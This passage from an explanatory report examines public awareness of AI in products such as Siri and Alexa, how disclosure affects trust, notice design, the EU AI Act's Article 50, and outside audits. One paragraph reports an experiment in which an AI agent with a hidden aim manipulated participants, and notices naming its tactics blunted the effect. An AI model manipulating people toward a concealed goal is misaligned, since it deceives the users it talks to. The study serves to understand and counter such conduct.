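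The AI effect also requires people to change their minds. In a survey today, someone who never thought of Google Search as AI would give the same answer as someone who once did but stopped. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same products over many years. The closest evidence comes from the surveys described earlier, in which the share of people unaware of the AI in social media hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. This shows no sign of the effect, but the period is very short.

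### Habit and breakdowns

Someone who sets a kitchen timer with Siri every evening thinks about the pasta, not speech recognition. Weiser notes that philosophers had described this kind of inattention long before computers. Martin Heidegger's term was "ready-to-hand", and the usual example is a hammer. A carpenter concentrates on the nail and looks at the hammer only when its head comes loose. Similarly, the cook will think about Siri when it sets the timer for fifty minutes instead of fifteen.

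People are more aware of voice assistants than of background models partly because a voice assistant's failures are easier to notice. The best speaker-identification model in Apple's published comparison failed to respond to about one in 19 of the phone owner's attempts. At 35 requests a week, that would be nearly two obvious failures. If a charging model makes a wrong prediction, the phone may be only 80 per cent full when its owner leaves for work, but the owner may never notice, or may blame the cable.

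Visible breakdowns are therefore a poor guide to which errors matter. People notice immediately when a timer rings late, but a false activation can record a conversation while nobody is looking at the phone. When Spotlight ranks a useful document thirtieth, the user sees plausible results and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

The evidence that habit makes people overlook the AI is indirect. Frequent Alexa users were more likely than others to mistake outside developers' skills for Alexa's own functions, which fits the idea that people stop examining what they use often. But people who spent more time online did better in Pew's quiz. Both results can be true if people pay less attention to a familiar product while using it but can still say what they know when asked. Researchers could test this by interrupting people shortly after a request, sometimes after a failure, and asking what they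 were thinking about. None of the studies described so far did this.

### When "AI" means a chatbot

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave many people a new example of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in 2026. If they mostly heard the term in connection with chatbots, it would be natural for them to think that AI means chatbots.

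Surveys seem to show a clear shift from robots to chatbots. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans in August 2023 which of ten options they thought of first in connection with AI, robotic automation came top with 20 per cent. In Pew's 2026 survey, chatbots led with 29 per cent, and robots and science fiction got only 8 per cent.

The shift is probably smaller than these figures suggest. YouGov's list split chatbots into text-generation tools (13 per cent) and customer support chatbots (10 per cent), which together exceeded robotic automation. Pew instead let people answer in their own words. When YouGov did the same, the most common themes were chatbots, robots and virtual assistants.

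Another YouGov poll that month gives better evidence that people apply their own idea of AI. YouGov asked whether particular technologies were examples of AI, and 76 per cent said yes for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, compared with 46 per cent for a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep. In Pew's quiz eight months earlier, the two had scored almost the same, with the tracker slightly ahead, but the multiple-choice format made the tracker easier to guess. YouGov asked for a direct judgment, and the chatbot was much closer to people's idea of AI.

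In a late 2023 survey, 4 in 10 Americans did not count chatbots and similar tools as AI. Gustafson and colleagues think this may reflect a "moving goalpost", where AI is whatever we don't have yet. That is possible, but one survey can't show a change over time, and the change would have had to happen within a year of ChatGPT's release. The result also conflicts with the idea that "AI" now simply means chatbots.

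A survey experiment could test whether people overlook the AI in a product because they don't know how it works or because they use the word "AI" narrowly. Researchers would ask half the participants whether their weather app uses AI, and the other half whether it contains software that learned from examples. If far more people said yes to the second question, many in the first group would know that the app contains such software but not call it AI. If few people said yes to either question, most would not know that the app contains it.

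Zhang and Dafoe came close to this when they randomly varied the term they used. People also underestimated how many of the products used machine learning, which suggests that the word "AI" is not the only problem. But only 9 per cent of people in a 2017 British survey had heard of "machine learning", so a new experiment would need plainer words.

### Whether it matters

Weiser gives a good reason to think that not noticing is harmless. Around 1900, a typical factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts, and everyone knew where it was. Small electric motors then made it possible to give each machine its own motor, and later to put many motors in one machine. An ordinary car in 1991 had 22 motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnets that move a part), according to its manual. Weiser writes that a very attentive driver might notice each one start, "but there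 would be no point to it."

The same is true of many models on a phone. Reading a three-second notice about each of the 320 files would take 16 minutes, and people would soon dismiss such notices unread. Owners lose very little by not knowing about the charging models.

But the comparison with motors doesn't hold for other models. A driver notices when a windscreen wiper's motor fails, but an owner may not notice when the wake-phrase detector wakes Siri by mistake. A motor also works equally well for every driver, while a speech recogniser makes more mistakes for some speakers than for others. People whom Siri understands well can't learn this from their own experience.

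Unlike a car's motor, models also handle personal information. The message filter processes private texts, and the wake-phrase detector processes the sound in the room. The inventory doesn't show that either sends anything to Apple, and running them on the phone protects the owner's privacy. The risk arises when a device stores or transmits the information.

Weiser wanted people to be able to forget about computers, but he warned that hundreds of connected computers in every room, all able to sense people nearby, could make earlier totalitarian states look like anarchy. Employers, officials and marketing firms could misuse the information. He recommended building in encryption from the start, and liked a rule proposed by Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that computers should have the same privacy safeguards as the physical world. A burglar who breaks through a locked door leaves evidence,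 and so should someone who breaks into a computer.

Finally, models can change without the owner doing anything. Agyemang and colleagues describe three ways in which models reach an Apple device. Some come with the operating system and change only when it does. Others arrive separately from system updates, through a system for trying out different versions, and the device downloads the rest when it needs them. Apple's servers could also send new sound models to the original "Hey Siri" detector.

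Three models on the test device also have settings that allow the phone to retrain them. One predicts how the owner will interact with people, another estimates network speed, and the third predicts which widgets the owner will use. The researchers didn't measure how often any of this happens, and a change may well be an improvement. But two iPhones with the same version of iOS can contain different models, so the results of a test that records only the iOS version may not apply to someone else's phone.

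People can benefit from knowing about these models without thinking about them all day. Someone who misses a text about a hospital appointment will look in the right place sooner if they know that the phone sorts messages. Someone who knows that Siri can activate by mistake can check whether it is listening before a private conversation.

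## What knowing about the AI does to trust and use

Accurate information about a voice assistant can raise or lower people's trust in it, depending on what they believed before. Someone who thinks their phone uploads everything it hears may trust Siri more after learning how the wake-phrase detector works, while someone who thinks no employee ever reads or hears a request may trust it less after learning about human review. Whether a change in trust is good depends on how much trust the product deserves.

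### Matching trust to reliability

Trust is calibrated when it matches what an AI system can reliably do, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026). For one kind of request, we can write the mismatch as

trust gap = success rate the user expects − actual success rate

A user who expects Siri to get 90 per cent of requests right trusts it too much if it gets fewer right than that, and too little if it gets more.

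| Request | Expected | Actual | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a timer | 90% | 99% | −9 points |
| Text a contact | 90% | 94% | −4 points |
| Find a plane ticket and send it | 90% | 77% | +13 points |

The user's trust is wrong for every kind of request, even though the average gap is zero. They waste time checking timers but send tickets without checking them. A warning that made them more doubtful about everything would help with the tickets, but they would waste even more time on timers.

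The right amount of trust also differs between people, because speech recognition makes more mistakes for some speakers than for others. Beyond accuracy, users rely on the company to keep its promises about their recordings, which they can't check by seeing whether the assistant responds correctly.

Most experiments on the subject measure only whether trust went up or down, so we have to work out separately whether the change was deserved.

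### When people admit to using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers did so (Ober, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 2025).

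Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by explaining that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology. Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the use of AI.

In a smaller follow-up from 2026, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One group saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol.

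Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group, 15 per cent lower than the 2.81 in the second. The effect size d, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 0.46. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who hadn't heard about ChatGPT would trust the director more about 63 per cent of the time. The sample was small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.82 points, but a second experiment with the same design found the same pattern.

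Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT also considered the director's way of working less typical, and the director less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice that something is unusual and then doubt the person's effort and sincerity. The experiment can't confirm that order, because it measured these opinions without changing them one at a time. If the explanation is right, the effect should weaken as using AI at work becomes normal. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, the researchers say it is unclear whether this will happen.

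Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins similarly found, in a study of 547 people with an analysis planned in advance, that participants thought less of messages that AI had written or helped to write. In advertising, however, disclosure helped in some cases and hurt in others, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust*. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts by Akpinar and colleagues, in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about whether AI had written the text. A disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. Disclosing AI use may do little damage to trust when readers already suspect it.

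#### Whether the lower trust was deserved

The letter was the same in both groups, so learning about ChatGPT gave participants no reason to think it was badly written. It did give them some information about how much effort the director had put into dismissing someone. Participants who saw only the loading symbol may have assumed that the director wrote every word, in which case the disclosure corrected a mistake. Trust fell, but the experiment can't show which group judged the director more accurately, because nobody measured how trustworthy the imaginary director was.

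The results also concern trust in the person using a tool. If Siri drafts a message to Mum and the sender admits it, Mum may find the message less sincere. We can infer very little from this about whether she would trust Siri to set her own alarm.

### Whether people who know more want AI less

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups about this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and between 64 and 74 per cent of each group expected it. All 36 senior managers they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

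Their seven studies mostly found the opposite. AI literacy here means objective knowledge, which the researchers usually measured with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions. The table covers the first five studies, with correlations calculated from the published test results. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which willingness fell as knowledge rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

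| Participants | Measure of willingness to use AI | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Attitudes to AI products and companies | −0.60 |
| 234 students | Using AI for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products and services | −0.07 |

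The large figure for countries is based on averages, which hide most of the differences between individuals, and the relationship weakened when the researchers allowed for how developed each country was. For individuals, the relationship is modest at best. A student who answered seven more questions correctly scored about 0.35 lower on a five-point scale of willingness to use AI. Over 40 per cent of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

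Tully and colleagues explain the link between lower AI literacy and greater interest in using AI by a feeling of magic. People who don't know how a program can write a poem are more impressed when it does, and more eager to use it. People with lower literacy tended to want AI more even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more.

If people who know less about AI are keener on it because it seems magical, that link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the final study, 1,006 people chose between AI and a person for various tasks. Those who knew more about AI were less keen on using it for tasks that seemed to require something distinctly human, but keener on using it for the other tasks, where the effect was about two thirds as strong. People with calibrated trust should show this kind of pattern, relying on Siri more readily for timers than for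 comfort after a bad day. But the researchers measured preferences and not how well the AI performed, so the study doesn't show that the more knowledgeable people chose correctly.

#### A second look at the data

Only the third study asked about people's past use of real products. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed that study's public data and confirmed the overall result. Because the original analysis had averaged five rather different kinds of tool, the reanalysis separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps.

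For the four other kinds of tool, people one standard deviation higher in literacy (the typical distance from the average) had 0.68 times the odds of having used one. That would lower a 50 per cent chance of having tried a tool to about 40 per cent. For writing assistants, the figure was 0.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the same personal characteristics as the original researchers did made the link for writing assistants stronger, and on some measures it was no longer plausibly due to chance, so the evidence for these tools depends on the method of analysis.

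The new analysis also shows that most of the difference is in whether people had ever tried a tool, not how heavily they used it. None of the five tools was a voice assistant. Siri comes with the phone, so people can use it without choosing to adopt an AI product.

These studies are all correlational. None involved teaching people about AI and then observing what happened, so they don't show whether explaining Siri to its users would make them use it less.

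### What Facebook users did after learning about the filter

An older study did follow people after they learned about the software behind a product they used. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked participants whether a friend's public post would definitely appear in their news feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 per cent) did not know that Facebook's software chose which posts to show.

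The researchers then displayed two columns, one with every post from the participant's friends and one with only the posts that Facebook had shown. Many participants were surprised or angry. Some had thought that a friend had stopped posting or no longer felt close to them, but the software had hidden the friend's posts.

The anger often faded once people saw what the filter had hidden. When participants could rearrange everything, they moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17 per cent of the posts. More than half came to appreciate the filter during the session.

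Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Of these, 83 per cent said they used Facebook differently, and 21 were trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they "liked". Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant had stopped using Facebook because she felt deceived.

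The study had no comparison group, and people who gave up on Facebook may have been less likely to reply. Even if all ten people who didn't answer had become less satisfied, 24 of the original 40 would not have. The study is also one of the few that show people's understanding improving, because participants stopped blaming their friends for decisions that software had made.

### Why the results seem to conflict

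Trusting a professor who admits to using AI for grading is different from trusting the program that does the grading. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), making an automatic grader more transparent led students to consider it more accurate, but no more of them wanted it to grade their tests. A professor who hands over the grading may seem to be avoiding work, but people expect a grading program to grade. Siri is in the same position as the program, and most people already know it uses AI, so being told this can't surprise them much.

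The content of the disclosure matters too, because knowing who wrote an argument doesn't reveal what is wrong with it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer, even though most participants believed the label.

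More specific notices had a much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). Participants talked to an AI agent that was trying to manipulate them, and one group saw notices that named its tactics. This group changed their beliefs less and trusted the agent's intentions less, with an average trust rating of 3.51 compared with 5.02 in the other group (d = 0.84). The lower trust was warranted because the agent had a hidden aim. But by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed that aim to everyone, both groups trusted AI in general less than before. The participants probably overcorrected, since one dishonest agent is weak evidence about all the others.

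People also react differently when they can act on what they learn. The Facebook users could change their settings and visit friends' pages, while the imaginary warehouse workers could only lower their opinion of their boss.

| Study | What people judged | What they knew or learned | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | A manager | He used ChatGPT for a letter | Nothing | Less trust |
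| Tully and colleagues | AI for various uses | Their existing knowledge of AI | Choose whether to use it | More knowledge, usually less willingness |
| Eslami and colleagues | A company's filter | Which posts it hid | Change settings and habits | Anger, then mostly stable satisfaction |
| Hedrih | Political messages | AI wrote them | Judge the argument | No change in persuasion |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | An AI agent | Which tactics it used | Resist them | Less persuasion, less trust |

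There is hardly any direct evidence on voice. *How to Disclose?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Schanke and colleagues in which people trusted voice agents more when the agents used cloned voices, and still did after learning that AI was involved. A cloned voice doesn't make an answer more accurate, so people may still have trusted these agents too much after disclosure.

### Telling users about human review

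No published experiment appears to have tested how voice assistant owners react when they learn that a person may review some of their requests, so we have to combine evidence from other products with what we know about assistants.

The effect on trust should depend on what the owner believed before. If a company reviews one request in 500, an owner who thought nobody ever listened should trust its privacy a little less after learning this, and one who thought employees heard everything should trust it more. If both adjust by the same amount, a survey of average trust would show "no effect", even though both owners now have a more accurate view.

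Neither has a reason to change their opinion of the assistant's accuracy. If anything, review helps engineers find mistakes. A study should therefore ask about accuracy and privacy separately, since a single question about "trust" would combine the two.

The owner might stop asking about a medical condition but keep setting timers. This would be sensible, and it would barely change the total number of requests. The Facebook study suggests that few people would give up the product, but that many would change their settings if they could find them.

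The number of people who switch off review isn't a good test of a notice. Suppose review is on by default for 100 users, of whom 40 object to it and 60 don't mind.

| Notice | Objectors who switch it off | Others who switch it off | Users with the setting they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| "Your data may be used to improve our services", which alarms people | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Who listens, how often and to what, with a switch | 35 | 3 | 92 |

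In this example, more people switch off review after the vague notice than after the specific one (50 compared with 38), but far more end up with a setting they don't want. The company also loses recordings from 17 more people who would have been happy to share them.

Each company would need a different notice. Someone who refuses to share audio with Apple could easily conclude that no one will read their words, although Apple may still review transcripts. Alexa's 2019 rules left review on unless users opted out, so someone who sees no notice can't know they have a choice.

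Companies may worry that telling people will reduce trust, and in the experiments on disclosure it usually did. But trust fell further when someone else revealed the secret. A company that employs thousands of reviewers can't count on all of them to keep quiet, and in 2019 many people learned about human review from journalists. The experiments weren't about voice recordings, though, so the size of the difference may not be the same for them.

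A company could test this by randomly giving some new users no notice, some a vague one and some a specific one. A month later, it could ask them who may hear their requests and which setting they want, then compare their answers with who may actually hear the requests and which setting they have. It would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent in the share who switch off review of their requests.

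### Designing a notice

#### When and how often

During set-up, people haven't used the device yet and want to start. A set-up notice has to cover the decisions they can't put off, such as whether to share audio. Other information is more useful later. For example, if a notice appears when Siri is first about to send a request to an outside service, the user can see what the notice refers to and still refuse.

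Timing a disclosure is harder with voice, because a speaker without a screen cannot display a written notice. Reading out "A person may listen to some of your requests so we can fix mistakes. You can change this in Settings" takes about eight seconds. Someone who makes 35 requests a week and heard this after every one would spend about four hours a year listening to it. A light or short tone works better for frequent events, such as the microphone turning on, if users know what it means. Longer explanations can wait until something changes, such as who may listen or where the recordings go.

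#### How specific

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles on 40 readers, with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust. Both disclosures made readers check sources more often, especially the detailed one. With only 40 readers, the study could have missed a small drop in trust from the one-line disclosure.

For calibrating trust, the extra checking is arguably more important than the drop in trust, because checking a source can show readers whether the article deserves to be trusted. A one-line label with a link to the details is a reasonable compromise, though the line has to contain the most important fact. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* cites focus groups in which people wanted more information than a bare label when AI had played a substantial part.

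The important facts about human review are who may listen, which requests they may hear, how long the company keeps those requests, and how to refuse. A notice such as "We may use AI and human reviewers to improve your experience" includes none of these facts.

#### How notices fail

Many notices have no effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated paragraphs of advice that came with different disclaimers. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 across 378 ratings and stayed high whatever the disclaimer. Yet participants said the disclaimers influenced them moderately. So asking people whether they found a notice helpful is a poor way to find out whether it works.

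A notice that AI was used can also lower trust. In two experiments described in the Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma*, people trusted news less when they learned that AI had written it. But an "AI-generated" label looks the same on true and false stories, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

The warning "Siri can make mistakes" has the same weakness, because it applies equally to every answer. Suppose Siri gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the warning leads the user to check 20 at random. On average, the user will catch two mistakes. If Siri instead marked the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores, and these included seven of the mistakes, the same amount of checking would catch all seven. The builder would first have to show that the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. If it doesn't, users will check answers that didn't need checking and trust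 the unmarked ones more than they should.

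## Disclosure rules and checks from outside

A company may design a good notice and still decide not to show it. Laws can require companies to show one, and outsiders can check whether a product works the way its maker describes. Both matter most for AI that people don't notice, because regulators often learn about problems from complaints, and people are unlikely to complain about something they haven't noticed.

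### Why unnoticed AI gets less scrutiny

Suppose two faults in a phone model each affect 10,000 people. One makes timers ring late, and the other makes the message filter list texts about hospital appointments as promotions.

| | Late timers | Misfiled messages |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Notice that something went wrong | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Realise that the phone's software caused it | 8,000 | 200 |
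| Complain | 400 | 10 |

The numbers are illustrative. One in 20 of the people who identify the cause complain in both cases, but the timers produce 40 times as many complaints. A regulator that ranked faults by complaints would investigate the timers first, although a missed appointment can do far more harm. People also can't switch off a filter they have never heard of, or ask anyone to examine it.

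For the same reason, few users could complain about human review of their recordings before workers described it to journalists in 2019.

One view is that experts and regulators, not users, should be responsible for checking products, and that a product should be safe for people who never think about how it works. People who buy a kettle don't test its wiring, and they can't use their own phone to find out whether Siri fails more often for other speakers. A notice can even make matters worse if the company later argues that users knew about a problem and accepted it.

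Regulators have few engineers for the many products they oversee, and complaints are an easy way to find out where to look. An inspector also can't decide for users whether employees may hear their requests. It makes sense to rely on experts when finding a fault requires equipment or data from many people, and to inform users when the right setting depends on what they want.

### What Article 50 requires

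The EU's main disclosure rule for assistants is Article 50 of its AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces in its amended form. Its first paragraph requires the provider of an AI system intended to interact directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Siri's provider is therefore Apple, regardless of what Google contributed to the models.

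The provider doesn't have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious, given the circumstances, to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Some systems used in criminal investigations are also exempt. Otherwise, the provider must tell people clearly, no later than their first interaction.

Other paragraphs require providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions must tell those people. Organisations must also disclose deepfakes. They must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest too, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

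Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept that date for the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, but gave makers of generative systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks. That extra time ended on 2 December 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

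National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the assistant and the general-purpose model behind it. The office may therefore supervise the rebuilt Siri. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and authorities can also act without a complaint. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €400 billion could therefore be fined up to €12 billion.

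### Applying the rule to three products

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give many examples of what Article 50 covers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will probably follow them.

#### Siri

The guidelines list voice assistants among the systems covered. The Commission wants to limit the exception for systems that are obviously AI to cases that leave "almost no doubt", and says that a provider can't rely on it if the public, including children and people who know little about AI, can use the system. On this reading, Apple has to tell people that Siri is a machine, even if it argues that everyone knows, and this applies to the older Siri on European iPhones as well as to the rebuilt one.

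The guidelines suggest starting with a sentence such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the product an "assistant". A tone can support a spoken notice but can't replace it.

The duty applies to each person's first interaction, which makes it hard to meet on a shared speaker. A HomePod's owner may have seen a notice during set-up, but a guest who asks it for the weather has not, and the speaker may not detect that the guest is new. The guidelines say that one prominent notice per person is likely to be enough in most cases, but elsewhere they call for a notice at the start of an interactive session. If every request for a timer counted as a session, people would soon start ignoring the notice, an effect the guidelines warn about.

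If Siri only transcribes a message, such as "I'll be ten minutes late", the guidelines exempt it from the marking duty. If Siri rewrites the message in a new style, Apple may have to add a machine-readable mark, as far as that is technically feasible for such a short text. The recipient would not see the mark. Someone texting their mother doesn't have to tell her about the AI, because the Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

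#### A synthetic voice on the telephone

When an AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers hasn't chosen to use an assistant and may hear a voice that breathes and hesitates like a human one. The guidelines require the agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is calling for. The case for this rule is strongest here, because the person may have no other way of knowing they are talking to an AI.

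The disclosure duty doesn't apply if an employee makes the call and reads out answers that an AI suggests, since the AI doesn't interact with the other person directly. If a synthetic voice imitates a real person, the deepfake rule may also apply.

#### A model that sorts messages

The guidelines exclude spam filters, recommender systems and transcription tools because they don't hold a two-way exchange with people. A model that sorts a phone's text messages works in much the same way, so Article 50 almost certainly doesn't require a notice about it.

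| | Does someone have to disclose the AI? | What the disclosure need not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Siri answering a user | Yes, on the Commission's reading | What Siri hears by mistake, what Apple keeps and who may review it |
| An AI agent phoning a restaurant | Yes, at the start of the call | Whether the company behind the agent keeps a recording |
| A model sorting text messages | No | That the model exists |

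Article 50 therefore requires notices about the kind of AI that people already recognise best, and leaves out spam filters, which the fewest people recognised in Pew's quiz. This spares people many notices, but it means the rule helps them recognise when they are using AI much more than it helps them understand how it works.

### California's bot law and data-protection rights

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019 and is narrower than Article 50. As enacted, it forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. Unlike Article 50, SB 1001 requires proof of an intention to deceive.

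SB 1001 doesn't require Apple to disclose anything when someone sets a timer with Siri, because Siri is openly presented as a machine. The law probably doesn't cover the call to the restaurant either, since it concerns bots on websites and apps. Nor does it cover the message filter, which isn't presented as a person. A later California law on companion chatbots requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It exempts stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants, provided they don't sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke emotional responses.

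Data-protection law covers more because it applies to companies that handle personal data, whether or not their products seem human. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and ask what it uses the data for, who receives it and how long it keeps it. The company normally has one month to answer. In some circumstances, people can also demand that it delete the data or stop using it. These rights cover much of what Article 50 leaves out, including the transcripts that Siri's older system stores.

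Data requests only help people who already suspect that a company holds data. And if the message filter runs entirely on the phone and sends nothing out, the company may have no data to hand over, so a request would not reveal that the filter misplaces appointments.

According to the guidelines, AI may be such an important feature of a service that EU consumer law also requires the seller to mention it before the customer signs up, even if the use of AI is obvious.

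### What outsiders can find out on their own

Researchers don't always need a company's permission to test its products. They have played television sound to smart speakers to measure how often they woke by mistake, although this method can't show what happens on the company's servers. Searching a virtual iPhone revealed hundreds of AI models, but not how well each one works. Recording a device's internet traffic helps show where it sends data.

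#### Alexa and advertising

Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, investigated whether using Alexa affected the ads people saw on the web. They set up ten Echo speakers, each with a new Amazon account and its own internet address. They assigned nine accounts an interest each, such as fashion, pets or religion, installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in that category, and had a synthetic voice say the sample commands. The tenth had no skills and served as a control.

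A small computer acting as a router recorded where each speaker sent data, but encryption hid the content. Nearly all of the 450 skills communicated through Amazon, and 31 also contacted outside companies, some of which specialise in advertising and tracking. This method could not detect what Amazon did with the data on its own servers.

The researchers therefore looked for indirect evidence. Many websites auction their advertising space while the page loads, and some of the bids pass through the visitor's browser. Advertisers tend to bid more to reach people they know something about. The researchers visited the same websites from all ten accounts at the same time and compared the bids.

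Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids, but after the accounts had used the skills, the median bid was 1.9 to 5.2 times that of the control. With nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one apparently significant result 37 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹, if the comparisons were independent). After the researchers corrected for this, the bids were still significantly higher for six of the nine interests.

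The study's best-known figure, that bids were up to 30 times higher, is much weaker evidence. It compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average bid. The health and fitness account was also one of the three whose bids were not significantly higher overall.

The data that the researchers requested from Amazon gave more direct evidence. It listed fashion and beauty products among the fashion account's advertising interests. Some of Amazon's advertisements also seemed to match the skills an account had used. For example, only the health account, which had used a skill about air quality, saw an advertisement for a dehumidifier.

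The control account never used any skills, so higher bids could partly mean that advertisers value active Alexa users, whatever their interests. Each interest also had just one account, so anything unusual about that account would affect all the bids for that interest. A stronger test would assign each topic at random to several accounts and give the control accounts neutral requests, such as timers.

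Even so, the bids, records and advertisements together are good evidence that Amazon used Alexa activity to target advertising. Iqbal and colleagues found no clear statement of this in Amazon's policies at the time, but Amazon added one to its Alexa privacy pages after they released an early version of the paper. Ordinary users could hardly have discovered the practice by looking at their own advertisements.

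The results don't support the belief that smart speakers listen to private conversations to choose advertisements. The experiment used only deliberate commands, and the researchers studied how information about those commands was used, not how the recordings themselves were used.

The experiment also showed the limits of data requests. Amazon took about 12 days on average to return the interests. In a later round it sent no list of interests for five of the ten accounts, including the health account, which had received one before. Asking again did not help. Someone who received an incomplete reply could easily conclude that Amazon had inferred nothing about them.

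### What outsiders need the maker's help to check

Traffic recordings can show that a phone contacted Private Cloud Compute, but not whether the server deleted the request. To check that, researchers need access to the server's software. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes several tools that Apple released for this purpose in October 2024. They include a detailed security guide, the source code of some important parts, and an environment for running a nearly identical copy of the server software on a Mac. Researchers can also change the software to see how it behaves when something goes wrong.

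Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious kind of flaw. It has promised to publish all the compiled programs for the version in Google's data centres and to let some researchers test live servers there.

#### What researchers have confirmed

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined the software on an iPhone and on Macs and found that it does use the system Apple describes. A device first proves that it may use the service and receives a long-term token. Cryptography prevents Apple from linking this token to the user's identity. The device then exchanges the token for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. A relay run by another company forwards the request, so the server doesn't learn the device's internet address.

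The researchers then altered the tokens and watched how the live servers responded.

| What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|
| A one-time token works once | The same token worked between two and five times |
| The server checks that a one-time token came from the device's long-term token | Tokens from two different Macs worked together |
| The server checks the signature on the long-term token | The server accepted a token with its signature wiped out |

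These faults mostly weaken Apple's protection against people who overuse the service, and none of them let the researchers read anyone's requests. But Apple's published code contains the signature check, so someone who read only the code would have believed that the servers carried it out. Tests of a running service can therefore find differences that a review of its code would miss.

Dittmar and colleagues also found a value in the tokens that could link requests from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all the necessary parts only to the server that processes the request, which is supposed to delete them.

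The answers did not appear to depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with Apple's promise not to store requests but doesn't prove that Apple keeps it, since a server could store a request without using it in an answer.

Outsiders also can't be sure that the published source code matches the programs in use. Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source code and get an exact copy of the official program. Its compiled programs also lack many of the labels that would make them easier to read. The researchers worked with versions from before iOS 27 and did not test the servers in Google's data centres.

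#### A known program can still keep data

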